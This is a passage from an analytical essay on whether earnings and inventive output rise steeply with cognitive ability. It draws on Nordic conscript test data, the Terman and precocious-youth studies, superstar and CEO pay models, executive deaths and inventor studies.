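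These curves describe associations, so some of the extra income of men with high cognitive scores may come from their personalities. Scores on the Finnish army's personality test, which covers traits such as self-confidence and leadership motivation, correlate at 0.41 with cognitive scores and have a similar relationship with earnings.

### Possible reasons for the Swedish result

Terviö called the difference between Finland and Sweden a mystery, and Keuschnigg and colleagues do not seem to have published a reply to the Finnish and Norwegian results. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference. The top 1 percent of the Swedish sample was about 590 men, enough to measure their average ability to within about 0.08 SD either way. That margin might leave some doubt about the small dip at the very top, but not about the plateau, which covers a tenth of the sample.

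The Swedish and Finnish data may differ in what counts as earnings. Business owners can often take their income as dividends or as growth in the value of the firm, and the tax system may encourage them to. If the ablest owners in Sweden did so, their recorded wages would understate what they made. Terviö found that leaving business income out of the Finnish data made little difference. That is some evidence against this explanation, though it doesn't show what would happen if researchers could add capital income in both countries.

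Differences in effort on the test might also explain why the Swedish and Finnish curves differ. Swedes took the test before their military service, whereas Finns took it in the first weeks of service. Teenagers who don't try score below their ability. If future top earners were unusually likely to make little effort in Sweden but not in Finland, the Swedish curve would flatten, though it is hard to see why this would affect only the top tenth.

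The Finnish data also leave out men who never served, but these men are too few to matter much. The army tested over 85 percent of men in the top tenth of earners. The missing 15 percent would have to score 2 SDs lower than the rest to bring the group's average ability down by 0.3 SD.

Persistent Ruminator suggests that the Swedish men were at an earlier stage of their careers than the Finnish and Norwegian men, but the main Swedish result also uses earnings from ages 35 to 45. The Swedish results by career year are still a reason to regard the plateau as less definite than the main result implies. In the tenth year, average ability is roughly flat across the top four earnings percentiles, but in the 20th year it seems to keep rising with earnings, though more slowly above the 90th percentile.

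How the Swedish researchers chose their sample may matter more. Wash Park Prophet (2023), a blog that quotes the rules, reports that 670,203 men entered the Swedish labour market between 1991 and 2003. Only 59,387 remained after the researchers required Swedish birth, a test result from years when nearly everyone enlisted, and 11 years of earnings around the age of 40. Terviö also tried requiring all 11 years of earnings, and the Finnish curve hardly changed, but the Finnish study had no rule about when men started work. Swedes who took the test before 1978 were already in their thirties by 1991, so some of the sample seem to have entered full-time work unusually late. If many of these men had long educations and good but not enormous salaries, they would raise average ability just below the top. This is a guess, which anyone with access to the Swedish records could check by dropping the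 rule about when men entered the labour market.

Sweden may really differ from Norway and Finland. Böhm, in *Since You're So Rich, You Must*, used Swedish data to study the rapid growth of pay in finance and found no evidence that finance workers' talent had improved, either on average or at the top. Large salaries that don't depend on cognitive ability would help produce a plateau. But to explain the difference between the countries, finance would have to be larger in Sweden than in the other two, or reward ability less, and Terviö could not think of any economic mechanism that would make such similar countries differ.

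Low also reports the Swedish researchers' own caveat that the cleverest people may prefer interesting work, such as academic research, to the best-paid job. That preference could flatten the income curve without flattening the output curve, but it presumably exists in Finland too.

### Earnings over a whole career

Earnings between ages 35 and 45 cover only part of a career. In *The Effect of Early Cognitive Ability on Earnings Over the Life-Cycle*, Falch and Sandgren Massih used official registers to follow earnings from age 20 to 65. Their data came from a study that began in 1938 with all 1,542 third-grade pupils in the Swedish city of Malmö. They combined an IQ test, school grades and two teachers' ratings into one ability score.

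At ages 20 and 25, men earned about 6 percent more for each extra standard deviation of childhood ability. The figure rose to about 25 percent around age 40 and fell below 20 percent when the men were in their fifties. A study of young workers would show earnings rising much less steeply with ability than a study of the same people in mid-career. One reason for the rise may be that employers can't observe ability directly at first and learn about it from a worker's performance.

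The 25 percent figure comes from a coefficient of about 0.25 on log earnings, which strictly means 28 percent more per SD. If the curve is log-linear and an average man earns 100, men at +1, +2 and +3 SD earn 128, 165 and 212, so the gains per SD grow from 28 to 37 to 47. As with the OECD wage figures, the regression assumes this shape and doesn't test it.

Much of the gain came through education, which had a correlation of slightly over 0.5 with childhood ability. An earlier version of the study, *The effect of early cognitive ability on earnings over the life-cycle* (Falch and Sandgren, 2008), reports that holding years of education constant cut the return to ability by more than half after the first few years of work. With a fuller set of controls, the return averaged about 4 percent per SD over the career. The larger figures are better for judging the total effect of ability, since ability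 raises income partly by helping people get into university. However, they also include advantages that clever children get from their families.

The return was more than twice as large for men with an academic education as for men with only primary or vocational schooling. Since the academic group scored higher on average, this could mean that percentage gains grow with ability. It could equally mean that lawyers and engineers have more use for ability than factory workers, and that an able factory worker gains little from more ability.

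Swedish pay also became more equal during these men's careers. The spread of hourly earnings across the economy fell by about a third between the late 1960s and early 1980s, partly, according to one explanation, because unions pushed for equality. This flattens the curve of earnings against ability even if workers' output stays the same. Falch and Sandgren therefore repeated the analysis using each man's rank in the earnings distribution, which is less affected by changes in the spread of pay, and reached broadly the same conclusions about how the return to ability changed over a career.

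Most American estimates use the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth, which gave a military aptitude test to people who were 14 to 21 in 1979. These estimates also usually use log wages. Falch and Sandgren compare their results with several of these studies, which also found that the return to ability grows with experience. In one, the return was close to zero at the start of a career and peaked after about 20 years of work. The equivalent Malmö estimate peaked after about 35 years. With education held constant, the American returns were higher than the 4 percent in Malmö, perhaps because the Americans took the test later, when extra schooling had already raised some people's scores.

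The American survey is also poorly suited to separating ability from education. Only 1 percent of people with above-median scores had less than 12 years of schooling, so there are very few able people with little education to compare with the rest. In Malmö, by contrast, many able children left school after seven years.

Neither study has many people at the very top, but the psychologist Lewis Terman's study, which began in California in 1921, includes only people in that range. Terman selected 856 boys and 672 girls with IQs of at least 140, about the top 0.5 percent of children, and researchers followed them until 1991. Gensowski (2013) reconstructed earnings from age 18 to 75 for 595 of the men in *Personality, IQ, and Lifetime Earnings*. Their total earnings over those years averaged about 3.4 million dollars in 2010 prices.

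Even in this group, men with higher IQs earned more. With education, personality and family background held constant, one SD of IQ added about 160,000 dollars, or nearly 5 percent of average lifetime earnings. The effect was statistically significant for the men as a whole, but not for the more educated or the less educated men separately. The Los Angeles Times (2018) reports 184,100 dollars, or about 5 percent, from a later version of the study. Gensowski found almost no effect of IQ on the women's own earnings, and many of the women had little paid work.

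Comparisons with the general population need care because an SD here is 10.9 IQ points, the spread within Terman's group, rather than the usual 15. Taken at face value, a gain of 184,100 dollars per 10.9 points is about 250,000 dollars, or 7 to 8 percent, per 15 points. That is well below the Malmö figures for mid-career and would suggest that percentage returns shrink at the top.

But the IQ tests of the 1920s divided a child's "mental age" by actual age, which produced more very high scores than a bell curve has. The top 0.5 percent of a bell curve has an SD of only about 4.4 points. If we rescore Terman's men by rank, as a modern test would, the same 5 percent rise in earnings corresponds to 4.4 points, and 15 points would correspond to almost 20 percent, about the same as in Malmö for most of the career. The data therefore fit either shrinking or roughly constant percentage returns, depending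 on the IQ scale.

The second figure might still be too low. Selecting children for high scores also selects those who were lucky on the day of the test. Among children who all score above 140, luck therefore accounts for more of the remaining differences than it does in the general population, which weakens the apparent effect of IQ. The results are hard to reconcile with a complete plateau above an IQ of 120 or 130, at least for men of that generation, but they don't show that returns increase.

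### The spread of income at one score

Men with the same ability score earn very different amounts. In Malmö in 1968, when the return to ability was near its peak, the SD of men's log earnings was about 0.7, and ability at age ten explained only about 13 percent of the variation. Among men with the same score, the SD was about 0.65, so a man one SD above the typical earnings for his score earned 1.9 times the typical amount, and a man one SD below earned about half. Typical earnings at +3 SD of ability were 2.1 times those at average ability, only slightly more than the difference made by one SD of luck, character and everything else.

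If the spread of earnings is the same in percentage terms at every ability score, it is wider in money at higher scores. When the typical man of average ability earns 100, about two-thirds of men at that score earn between 52 and 192, while about two-thirds of men at +2 SD earn between 86 and 317. Many men of average ability therefore earn more than many men at +2 SD.

Personality explains part of the spread in earnings among Terman's men. According to the Los Angeles Times, an extra standard deviation of conscientiousness was associated with $567,000 more in lifetime earnings, about three times the figure for IQ, and an extra standard deviation of extraversion with $490,100 more. More agreeable men earned less.

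In Finland, the ability scores of high and low earners also overlap widely. A man who outscores three-quarters of the men at the 10th earnings percentile would be only slightly above the median score at the 80th. The overlap shrinks towards the top, where the middle half of scores spans 0.9 SD, compared with about 1.5 SD among the lower half of earners.

A population register could still show the shape of the curve, because averages over many people are precise even when individuals vary this much. Among 350,000 men, about 470 should score above +3 SD. If their incomes varied as much as those in Malmö, their average income would be accurate to within about 7 percent. At +3 SD, a log-linear curve that adds 28 percent per SD is 15 percent higher than a straight line with the same increase over the first SD, so researchers could use the register to distinguish between them.

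The existing data are poorly suited to testing whether earnings rise faster at the top of the ability range. The top category of the nine-point scale includes everyone above +1.75 SD, an IQ of about 126. The underlying scores are more detailed, but they help only if the test had enough hard questions to separate men at +2 SD from men at +3 SD. Researchers would also need uncapped earnings data that include business and capital income, and would have to plot average income in euros against ability in SDs.

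Checking the Swedish plateau directly would be easier. Terviö (2024), in *steeper-at-the-top*, provides the code for the Finnish and Norwegian analyses along with summary tables. The individual records are confidential, and access requires a permit from each country's statistical authority. A researcher with access to the Swedish records could adapt the code to them, include all the men the army tested, and see whether the plateau remains.

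## Whether large differences in pay show large differences in output

Researchers use earnings in place of output because governments record earnings for whole populations, whereas hardly anyone measures output. But buyers decide what to pay by comparing one person's work with the next best on offer, so a slight difference in quality can produce a huge difference in income. *The Economics of Superstars* (1981), by the economist Sherwin Rosen, explains how.

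Rosen's explanation has two parts. First, buyers don't treat several mediocre performances as a substitute for one good one, partly because each performance takes up an evening however good it is. Second, one person can serve a large market without doing much more work than a small one would take.

Suppose listeners value a concert at one euro per point of quality, and going out costs them 80 euros in travel and lost time. A singer of quality 100 can then charge 20 euros, and one of quality 110 can charge 30. The cost of admitting one more listener rises by one euro for every thousand already admitted, so each singer stops selling tickets when that cost reaches the ticket price.

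| Quality | Ticket price | Listeners | Income after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | €20 | 20,000 | €200,000 |
| 110 | €30 | 30,000 | €450,000 |
| 120 | €40 | 40,000 | €800,000 |
| 130 | €50 | 50,000 | €1,250,000 |

Quality rises by ten points from each singer to the next, but the gain in income grows from 250,000 to 350,000 to 450,000 euros. Income is convex in quality because a better singer earns more per listener and has more listeners. The best of the four is 30 percent better than the worst and earns more than six times as much.

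Recordings make the effect stronger. Suppose a million people would each pay up to 10 euros for one singer's album and up to 10.10 euros for another's, nobody wants both, and copies cost nothing. The better singer can charge just under 10 cents and win every customer, because the rival can't charge less than zero. The better singer earns about 100,000 euros and the rival earns nothing, although their albums differ in quality by only 1 percent. If the rival then improves by 1 percent, the star's income disappears, even though the star sings as well as before. Adler (2005) notes in *Stardom and Talent* that the same holds in Rosen's model, where one of several equally gifted artists may serve the whole market and still be poor. Income in such a market depends on the star's lead over the next best person and on the number of buyers.

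Pay varies more in jobs where one person's work can reach many people. Epoch AI finds that American actors at the 90th percentile of pay in their occupation earn 4.2 times as much as the median actor, while the ratio for truck drivers is 1.4. That fits Rosen's account, though luck may also matter more in acting than in driving.

### Chief executives

A chief executive's decisions affect a whole company, so a given improvement in those decisions is worth more at a larger one. Terviö (2008), in *The Difference That CEOs Make*, and Gabaix and Landier, in *Why Has CEO Pay Increased So Much?*, both build models of executive pay on this idea. In these "assignment models", the largest firm gains most from talent and outbids the others for the best executive, the second largest hires the second best, and so on down the ranking. In the simplest version, the extra pay for being slightly more talented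 than the next executive down is

step in pay = *C* × size of firm × step in talent

where *C* measures how strongly talent affects a firm's value. A step in talent that adds 0.01 percent to a firm's value is worth 100,000 dollars at a firm worth 1 billion dollars, and 10 million at a firm worth 100 billion. An executive's pay is the lowest executive's pay plus all the steps in between, so it can rise convexly even if every step in talent is the same size.

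Gabaix and Landier fitted their model to American data for 2004, when the 250th largest firm was worth about 25 billion dollars and median pay among the 500 best-paid executives was 8.34 million. In their model, replacing that firm's chief executive for a year with the best one in the country, at no extra cost, would raise the firm's value by 0.016 percent, or about 4 million dollars. Yet the best executive would earn 530 percent more than the 250th, or about 44 million dollars more. A firm worth 500 billion dollars could afford this because the same difference in talent would raise its value by about 80 million dollars.

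The conclusion that the talent gap is small needs little of the algebra. If an executive who costs 25 million dollars more than the current one could add over 0.1 percent to the value of a 25-billion-dollar firm, the firm would gain by hiring that person. Since the firm doesn't hire that person, the added value must be at most 0.1 percent. This assumes that firms judge talent well and can freely replace their executives.

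The calibration also implies that talent has a ceiling, *T*max, and that near the ceiling

pay ∝ 1 / √(*T*max − *T*)

Halving the remaining distance to the ceiling raises pay by 41 percent. Closing 99 percent of that distance multiplies pay by ten, even if the distance was tiny.

Terviö likewise found that pay varies mostly because firms differ, and that the implied differences in ability are small. *Difference That CEOs Make* (Terviö 2007), a set of slides on the model, values the scarce ability of executives at the 1,000 largest American firms at 21 to 25 billion dollars in 2004. According to the blog Economic Logic (2008), that was about 0.15 percent of the firms' market value, and the executives received 7.1 billion dollars for that ability.

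These models infer talent from pay and firm size, so they can't show how either changes with a test score. In *Superstars and Mediocrities*, a lecture on the model, Autor (2018) points out that the model's measure of ability is essentially ordinal, like a test score.

The models explain how pay can change while ability stays the same. Gabaix, Landier and Sauvagnat, in *CEO Pay and Firm Size*, report that American firms lost 17 percent of their value between 2007 and 2009, while executive pay fell by 28 percent. Over the next two years, firm value rose by 19 percent and pay by 22 percent. Executives' ability presumably didn't change much over those years. The models fit the longer record less well. Executive pay hardly moved between 1936 and 1970, and Gabaix and Landier accept that their basic model can't explain this.

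Competition can also spread overpayment from a few firms to the rest. In the same model, if a tenth of firms decide to pay their executives twice as much as similar firms do, every executive's pay roughly doubles.

### Large pay gaps between equally able people

Promotions can create pay gaps between equally able people. Lazear and Rosen (1981), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, analysed firms that pay workers by rank instead of output. They showed that this can motivate workers as efficiently as paying for output, provided the workers don't mind risk.

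For example, suppose two equally able managers compete for one promotion, and luck varies each one's output with an SD of 20,000 euros. If luck follows a bell curve, producing 1,000 euros more output raises a manager's chance of winning by about 1.4 percentage points. For that increase to be worth 1,000 euros to the manager, the winner must be paid about 71,000 euros more than the loser. The winner's output will be only about 23,000 euros higher on average, and all of that difference is due to luck. Doubling the SD of luck doubles the pay gap the firm needs to offer, so pay gaps can be largest in jobs where winning is the weakest evidence of ability.

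Stars can also earn a lot because it is expensive for employers to discover others like them. Autor illustrates this with a film industry in which each film costs 4 million dollars and its quality equals the star's talent. Talent is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100, and nobody knows a newcomer's talent until their first film comes out. Newcomers average 50, so for studios to break even on them, each point of quality must sell for 80,000 dollars. A proven star with a talent of 60 then earns 800,000 dollars per film. One with a talent of 100 is 67 percent better but earns five times as much, 4 million dollars per film.

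If newcomers could borrow to pay for their own trials, studios would try more of them and keep only the best. With careers of 16 films, the same assumptions imply that only people with a talent above 80 would stay and the price per point of talent would fall to 50,000 dollars. The star with a talent of 100 would then earn 1 million dollars for making the same film.

Adler has gone further, arguing since 1985 that stars need not be more talented than their rivals. People enjoy music or books more when they know more about them, and they learn partly by talking to friends and reading the news, so they benefit from liking what other people like. If listeners first choose at random among equally good singers, one singer will happen to get slightly more fans. Other listeners then switch to that singer to have something in common, and the lead grows. An equally good rival can't win them back by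 charging less, because a cheaper ticket doesn't give them more people to discuss the concert with.

This explanation suits entertainment better than most work. A factory owner has little reason to choose an engineer because other factory owners talk about the same one. But the explanation may account for some of the public fame of scientists. Adler repeats an account of Albert Einstein's arrival in New York in 1921 with a Zionist delegation. Thousands of people went to the port to greet the delegation, but newspapers reported that they had come for Einstein and relativity, and the interviews that followed helped make him the symbol of genius. On this account, other physicists who had contributed as much never became as famous.

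Some workers earn more because of the industry they are in. *Since You're So Rich, You Must Be Really Smart* (Böhm, Metzger and Strömberg, 2018) reports that average pay in finance rose from 110 percent of the private-sector average in the mid-1980s to 170 percent in 2014, in both Sweden and the United States. Yet it found no improvement in the talent of Swedish finance workers. Pay rose in almost all the common occupations within finance, including secretaries and doorkeepers, whose work is unlikely to require special financial skills. Böhm and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that financial firms made larger excess profits and shared them with their staff.

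### AI researchers

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that superstar AI researchers earn more than $30 million a year. That is over ten times the pay of most of their colleagues at the leading companies, and hundreds of times the pay of a postdoctoral researcher who earns about $50,000. AI research meets both of Rosen's conditions. A handful of models serve almost a billion ChatGPT users, so one person's improvement can reach all those users. Companies also have limited computing power, so they can't easily make up for poor choices by hiring more people to run more experiments.

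Epoch AI imagines a company that can run ten large experiments at a time. A superstar gets useful insights from three of the ten, and a very good researcher from two. Hiring more very good researchers doesn't help much, because they get the same two insights. The next table adds invented dollar amounts, assuming that each insight is worth $100 million to the company and that very good researchers are common enough to hire for $1 million.

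| | Very good researcher | Superstar |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments | 10 | 10 |
| Useful insights | 2 | 3 |
| Value to the company | $200 million | $300 million |
| Highest pay that makes sense | $1 million | $101 million |

The superstar produces 1.5 times as much and can earn 101 times as much. The company can reasonably pay this because the third insight is worth 100 million dollars. The difference between the two salaries correctly measures what the superstar adds, but their ratio is almost useless for judging relative output.

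The example depends on the very good researchers all finding the same two insights. If they had different strengths, a company could combine their insights and might match the superstar's three. The superstar's pay would then fall towards theirs.

A researcher's value to an employer may also be truly convex in quality. A sensible company gives more computing power to people who use it well, just as larger firms hire better executives. If the superstar gets enough for 30 experiments and still succeeds with three in ten, the result is nine insights, 4.5 times the two that the very good researcher gets from ten experiments. Those insights are real output, but the very good researcher would have found six with the same resources, so the difference in judgement is still a factor of 1.5. Comparing people's publications or discoveries can therefore exaggerate differences in skill for the same reason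 that comparing their pay does.

Competition between companies raises pay further. If the winner of a race to automate much of human work would gain $1 trillion, a researcher who raises a company's chance of winning by a hundredth of a percentage point is worth $100 million to it. Meta reportedly offered researchers at OpenAI packages of that size. Such pay can exceed what the work is worth to society, because one company's gain is partly another's loss. Epoch AI compares this to high-frequency traders, who spend huge sums to trade slightly faster than their rivals.

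Top researchers may also earn more because they manage teams, or because they know the results of expensive experiments that a rival hasn't run. Someone who knows that a $50 million experiment failed can save a new employer that much without being any better at research. Companies may also misjudge how much a researcher's quality matters.

None of this shows that the gap in research quality is small. Epoch AI knows of no good way to measure the gap, since existing tests use small, isolated tasks that are much simpler than research inside a large company. Epoch AI expects top pay to keep rising as AI use grows, which could happen even if the best researchers' lead in quality stayed the same.

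### Value that the producer doesn't capture

Pay can also understate output. Employers pay for the part of a person's work that they can sell or otherwise benefit from. When a mathematician publishes a theorem or a biologist publishes a technique, anyone can use it without paying. Patents help, but they expire, and an inventor's employer usually owns them. The economist William Nordhaus estimated that in the second half of the twentieth century, American innovators captured only about 2 percent of the social value of their innovations. That figure refers to profits, of which an employed inventor may receive only a small part.

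Two scientists might make discoveries worth 1 million and 10 million euros a year to the world. If their university captures 2 percent of this value, passes it all on to them, and pays each another 80,000 euros for teaching, they earn 100,000 and 280,000 euros. The second scientist's output is worth ten times as much as the first's, but her pay is only 2.8 times as high. If her work is more fundamental, and so harder to sell, the university might capture only 0.5 percent of its value. She would then earn 130,000 euros, just 30 percent more than the first scientist.

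Earnings could therefore rise slowly with ability, or even flatten, while the value of scientific work rose steeply. The modest returns to IQ among Terman's men are weak evidence of how much more the ablest of them discovered. Even for executives, much of the value of their ability seems to go to others. They were paid 7.1 billion dollars in 2004, about a third of what Terviö thought their scarce ability was worth.

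These errors do not cancel out. Pop stars' incomes probably exaggerate differences in the quality of their work, while university salaries probably hide differences in the value of research. A study that puts both groups on one earnings curve will mix the two errors in proportions that depend on who chooses which career.

### Sudden deaths of executives

Economists can check whether talent gaps between chief executives are as small as the assignment models imply by looking at share prices when one dies suddenly. Jenter, Matveyev and Roth (2026), in *Good and Bad CEOs*, studied 152 sudden deaths, such as those in car and plane crashes, at American listed companies between 1980 and 2012. On average, share prices fell by about 1 percent over the four days around the news, a change too small to distinguish from chance. But in a tenth of cases they fell by at least 13 percent, and in another tenth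 they rose by at least 11 percent. Some of that movement would have happened anyway, but on average prices moved 3.6 percentage points more than usual, in either direction.

Share prices reflect what investors expect, and investors might exaggerate the importance of a famous boss, so Jenter and colleagues also looked at how the firms performed afterwards. Firms whose share prices had reacted worst tended to become less profitable relative to similar firms, while those whose prices had reacted best tended to become more profitable. Over three years, the failure rate was 8.5 percentage points higher than that of similar firms in the first group and 5.7 points lower in the second. Investors therefore seem to have had some idea which executives were good.

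These effects are far larger than the 0.016 percent that Gabaix and Landier calculated. Their figure is for one year, but even ten years under the better executive would add only about 0.16 percent. The results differ partly because a death replaces one executive with a particular successor, who may suit the firm better or worse, whereas the model ranks all executives by one general talent. The effect of a death also varies with firm size. Share prices fell by 6.7 percent on average among the smallest third of firms but rose by 1.6 percent among the largest third, which are closer in size to the very large firms in the model.

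The model also assumes that every firm already has the best executive it can afford. But share prices sometimes rise when an executive dies, which would never happen if that were true. They rose most after the deaths of old founders, by 7 percent on average, perhaps because founders have enough control to stay on too long. When firms keep the wrong executives, pay doesn't show how much executives differ. Gabaix and Landier say that true talent must vary more than they estimate, because their estimate reflects only the differences that the market can detect.

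Pay is still related to what executives contribute. Nguyen and Nielsen (2014), in *What death can tell*, examined the sudden deaths of 149 top American executives, including 81 chief executives. Share prices fell further when the executive had earned more than is usual for the firm's size and industry. Nguyen and Nielsen estimate that chief executives keep about 65 percent of any extra value they bring, so one who earns an extra million dollars typically brings the firm about 1.5 million. They also estimate that skill differences between executives have an SD of at most 5.6 percent of firm value. Share prices rose after 63 of the 149 deaths, which suggests that shareholders expected to be better off with someone else at that executive's salary.

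## How steeply the chance of becoming an inventor or leading scientist rises with test scores

Counts of patents and research papers measure what people produce, so they avoid some of the problems with pay. Several studies have linked such records to tests that the same people took as children or conscripts. The outcome in most of these studies is whether a person ever obtained a patent, a doctorate or a post at a leading university, rather than how much they produced after becoming an inventor or scientist. Ability could matter a great deal for entering these careers but much less for output within them.

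### Finnish conscripts

Aghion, Akcigit and colleagues (2023), in *Parental Education and Invention*, linked European patent records to Finnish population registers. They also had army ability test results for about 422,000 men born from 1961 onwards. They used the visuospatial part, in which conscripts complete patterns, because schooling seems to affect it less than the verbal and arithmetic parts.

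Men with the very highest visuospatial scores were five to six times as likely to be inventors as men with middling scores. Terviö, describing the same result, puts the share of inventors at about 7 percent among men with the highest score and under 1 percent among men below the median. The share among all Finnish men in the larger study was 1.2 percent. When Aghion and colleagues used the whole test instead of only the visuospatial part, the chance of being an inventor rose even more sharply at the top.

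Their graph plots IQ in percentiles, which exaggerates the rise at the top, but the curve must also bend upward when we measure ability in SDs. Men in the top 1 percent average about 2.7 SDs above the mean. If the chance of inventing rose in a straight line from the middle to 5.5 times the middle rate at that point, each SD would add 1.7 times the middle rate. That line would reach zero at an IQ of about 91. The chance can't be negative below that score, so the curve must be flatter at the bottom than at the top.

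### New York schoolchildren

Bell, Chetty and colleagues (2017), in *Who Becomes an Inventor in America?*, linked American patent and tax records to New York City school district records. Their sample has about 430,000 children born between 1979 and 1985, of whom 452 had applied for or received a patent by 2014. The ability score is a mathematics test from third grade, when the children were about eight. Once the mathematics scores were known, English scores didn't help predict who would invent.

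Bell and colleagues found that, among children whose parents were in the top fifth of incomes in the sample, those with high test scores were much more likely to become inventors than those with low scores. The chance of becoming an inventor rose far less with scores among other children. In the top 5 percent of scores, children from high-income families were more than twice as likely to become inventors as children from other families.

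The flatter curve, for lower-income children, is still steep in percentage terms. The high-income children scored 0.65 SD higher on average, and 1.93 in every 1,000 of them became inventors, compared with 0.52 in every 1,000 lower-income children. Bell and colleagues calculated that if the lower-income children had had the same scores as the high-income ones, but still invented at the rate usual for their own group at each score, 0.96 in every 1,000 would have become inventors, an increase of 85 percent. If the curve is log-linear, each SD multiplies a lower-income child's chance of inventing by about 2.6. The gains look small on the graph because they start from a very low base.

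The New York data include too few inventors to show the exact shape of either curve. Each curve has 20 points, one for each twentieth of the scores, and the average point is based on about 11 inventors, so chance alone would typically move a point up or down by 30 percent. The top point also combines everyone above the 95th percentile, and spacing the points evenly by percentile again exaggerates the rise at the end.

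The oldest people in the sample were about 35 in 2014, so the study misses anyone who first invented later. If more able people invent earlier as well as more often, the curves are steeper than they would be if the study covered whole careers.

### A straight line and a cut-off

A steep curve for the chance of inventing doesn't require ability to have a growing effect. Suppose everyone has some degree of inventiveness, which depends partly on ability and partly on other things such as persistence, interests and luck:

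inventiveness = 0.5 × ability + everything else

Ability is measured in SDs, and inventiveness has an SD of 1 across the population. The other influences on inventiveness follow a bell curve and are unrelated to ability. Each SD of ability therefore adds half a unit of inventiveness, at every level of ability. People become inventors if their inventiveness is above 2.5, and the middle column of the table gives the share who do at each ability score.

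| Ability score | Chance of becoming an inventor | Chance with half a unit less inventiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| +1 SD | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| +2 SD | 4.2% | 1.0% |
| +3 SD | 12.4% | 4.2% |

Going from average ability to +1 SD adds less than one percentage point to the chance of becoming an inventor, the next SD adds about three, and the one after that about eight. The chance rises in a steeply convex curve, even though inventiveness itself rises linearly with ability, because the cut-off for becoming an inventor is far out in the tail of the bell curve. An average person needs a very rare combination of other factors to reach it, while someone at +3 SD needs a much more common one.

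The factor by which the chance rises at each step shrinks from five to three, so the curve isn't log-linear. It would reach 50 percent at +5 SD and then flatten as it approached 100 percent. If the chance kept rising by the same factor as in the first few steps, it would eventually exceed 100 percent.

The Finnish figures fit an even weaker link between ability and inventiveness. If the correlation is 0.3 instead of 0.5, and 1.2 percent of men pass the cut-off, the chance of inventing is 0.9 percent for a man of average ability and about 6 percent for a man in the top 1 percent. That is close to what Terviö reports. The match doesn't prove the model is right, because the effect of ability on inventiveness could also grow as ability rises, with luck playing a different role. But it means the steep Finnish curve can't be used as evidence of a growing effect.

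The same model can produce the two New York curves. Suppose growing up in a poorer family lowers a child's inventiveness by half a unit, perhaps through worse schools. The right-hand column of the table shows the result, which is the middle column moved down by one row. The step from +1 to +2 SD now adds 0.9 percentage points instead of 3.1. Plotting both columns would give one steep curve and one nearly flat one, although ability adds the same amount of inventiveness in both groups. The real gap in New York is smaller, about a factor of two at the same score, so a smaller loss would be enough to produce it.

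Alternatively, half of the poorer children may never consider a career in which they might invent something. That would halve their chance of becoming inventors at every score, which would also make their curve look flatter.

### Within the top 1 percent

The psychologist Julian Stanley started the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth in 1971 to follow people at the very top of the ability range. Children took the SAT at 12 or 13, several years earlier than usual, because most school tests are too easy to distinguish a child at the 99th percentile from one at the 99.9th.

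Wai, Lubinski and Benbow (2005), in *Creativity and Occupational Accomplishments Among Intellectually Precocious Youths*, followed 1,975 participants from the top 1 percent of ability for 20 years. Even within this group, test scores at age 13 predicted who would earn a doctorate, obtain a patent or get a tenure-track post at one of the 50 leading American universities. This is hard to reconcile with the threshold hypothesis, at least in the version that says higher ability stops mattering above an IQ of 120.

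This result, like the Finnish one, doesn't require increasing returns. On a bell curve, the bottom quarter of the top 1 percent averages about 2.4 SDs above the mean and the top quarter about 3.1. In the model with a cut-off at 2.5, about 7 percent of the bottom quarter and 14 percent of the top quarter would become inventors. Success rates could therefore double within the top 1 percent even if each SD of ability added the same amount of inventiveness.

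International Mathematical Olympiad scores distinguish among people of even higher ability. Each country sends up to six school students, who work on six problems worth seven points each. Agarwal and Gaule (2020), in *Invisible Geniuses*, traced the careers of about 4,700 people who competed between 1981 and 2000. Each extra point was associated with 2.6 percent more mathematics papers and 4.5 percent more citations. Compounded over ten points, those rates give 29 percent more papers and 55 percent more citations.

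Like the wage regressions, the method assumes a constant percentage gain per point. Olympiad points also need not represent equal steps in ability. The first few points on a problem might require the key idea, while the last might reward a tidy proof. The study is good evidence that talent still matters among some of the best young mathematicians in the world, but it doesn't show whether each further step in talent matters more than the one before.

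Agarwal and Gaule also found that an Olympiad gold medallist was about 50 times as likely to win a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, as someone with a doctorate from one of the ten best mathematics departments. Ratios like this depend on how rare the achievement is. In the model, people at +3 SD are three times as likely as people at +2 SD to pass a cut-off of 2.5 but seven times as likely to pass a cut-off of 4, even though their advantage in inventiveness is half a unit in both cases. A factor of 50 for Fields Medals is therefore compatible with a much smaller difference in what the typical gold medallist and the typical graduate produce.

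### Output after people enter the field

If a cut-off decides who becomes an inventor, ability may predict very little of the differences in inventiveness among those who pass it. In the model, people at +3 SD in ability are 64 times as likely to become inventors as people of average ability, but those who do are only slightly more inventive, averaging 2.93 against 2.75. The inventors of average ability passed the cut-off because they were unusually strong in the other things inventiveness depends on, and they keep those strengths when they start work.

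The two findings matter to different people. Suppose every inventor produces three patents, whatever their test score. Expected patents per child would still rise convexly with ability, from about 0.006 for an average child to 0.37 at +3 SD. Test scores would therefore be useful to a government deciding which children to encourage towards science, but not to a company choosing among people who already have patents.

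The New York and Finnish curves count inventors rather than inventions, so a person with one patent application adds as much to the curve as a person with dozens. Among the 1.2 million American inventors in the tax records, the median number of applications is one and the standard deviation is 11. The average Finnish patent has two inventors and one patent has 14, and everyone listed counts as an inventor regardless of how much they contributed.

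Bell and colleagues compare inventors' output by background, not by test score. Inventors who were women, minorities or from low-income families received about as many citations as other inventors. This helps to explain why the poorer children's curve is flatter. If employers or patent lawyers had held people from poor families to a higher standard, the few who met it would have been more inventive than inventors from richer families, and their patents would presumably have received more citations. Similar citations fit better with the idea that many able children from poor families had no exposure to the field.

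Finnish data give a similar result for parents' education. People with at least one parent who had a master's degree were 1.6 percentage points more likely to become inventors, and they had about 0.05 more patents each. That is about three patents for each additional inventor, close to the Finnish inventors' average of 3.2. Educated parents therefore seem to raise the number of inventors without making each inventor more prolific. Anyone with the Finnish data could do the same calculation for IQ. A result well above 3.2 would suggest that abler inventors also produce more.

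*Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity* (Park, Lubinski and Benbow, 2008) followed 1,586 participants in the precocious youth study for more than 25 years and compared people whose highest degrees were at the same level. Those with higher mathematics scores at age 13 were more likely to have a patent or a scientific publication, both among people with doctorates and among people with only a bachelor's or master's degree. So ability does more than help people get degrees. But a doctorate in law or history seldom leads to a patent, so some of the difference may come from the choice of subject. Having at least one patent or publication also doesn't show how much each person produced.

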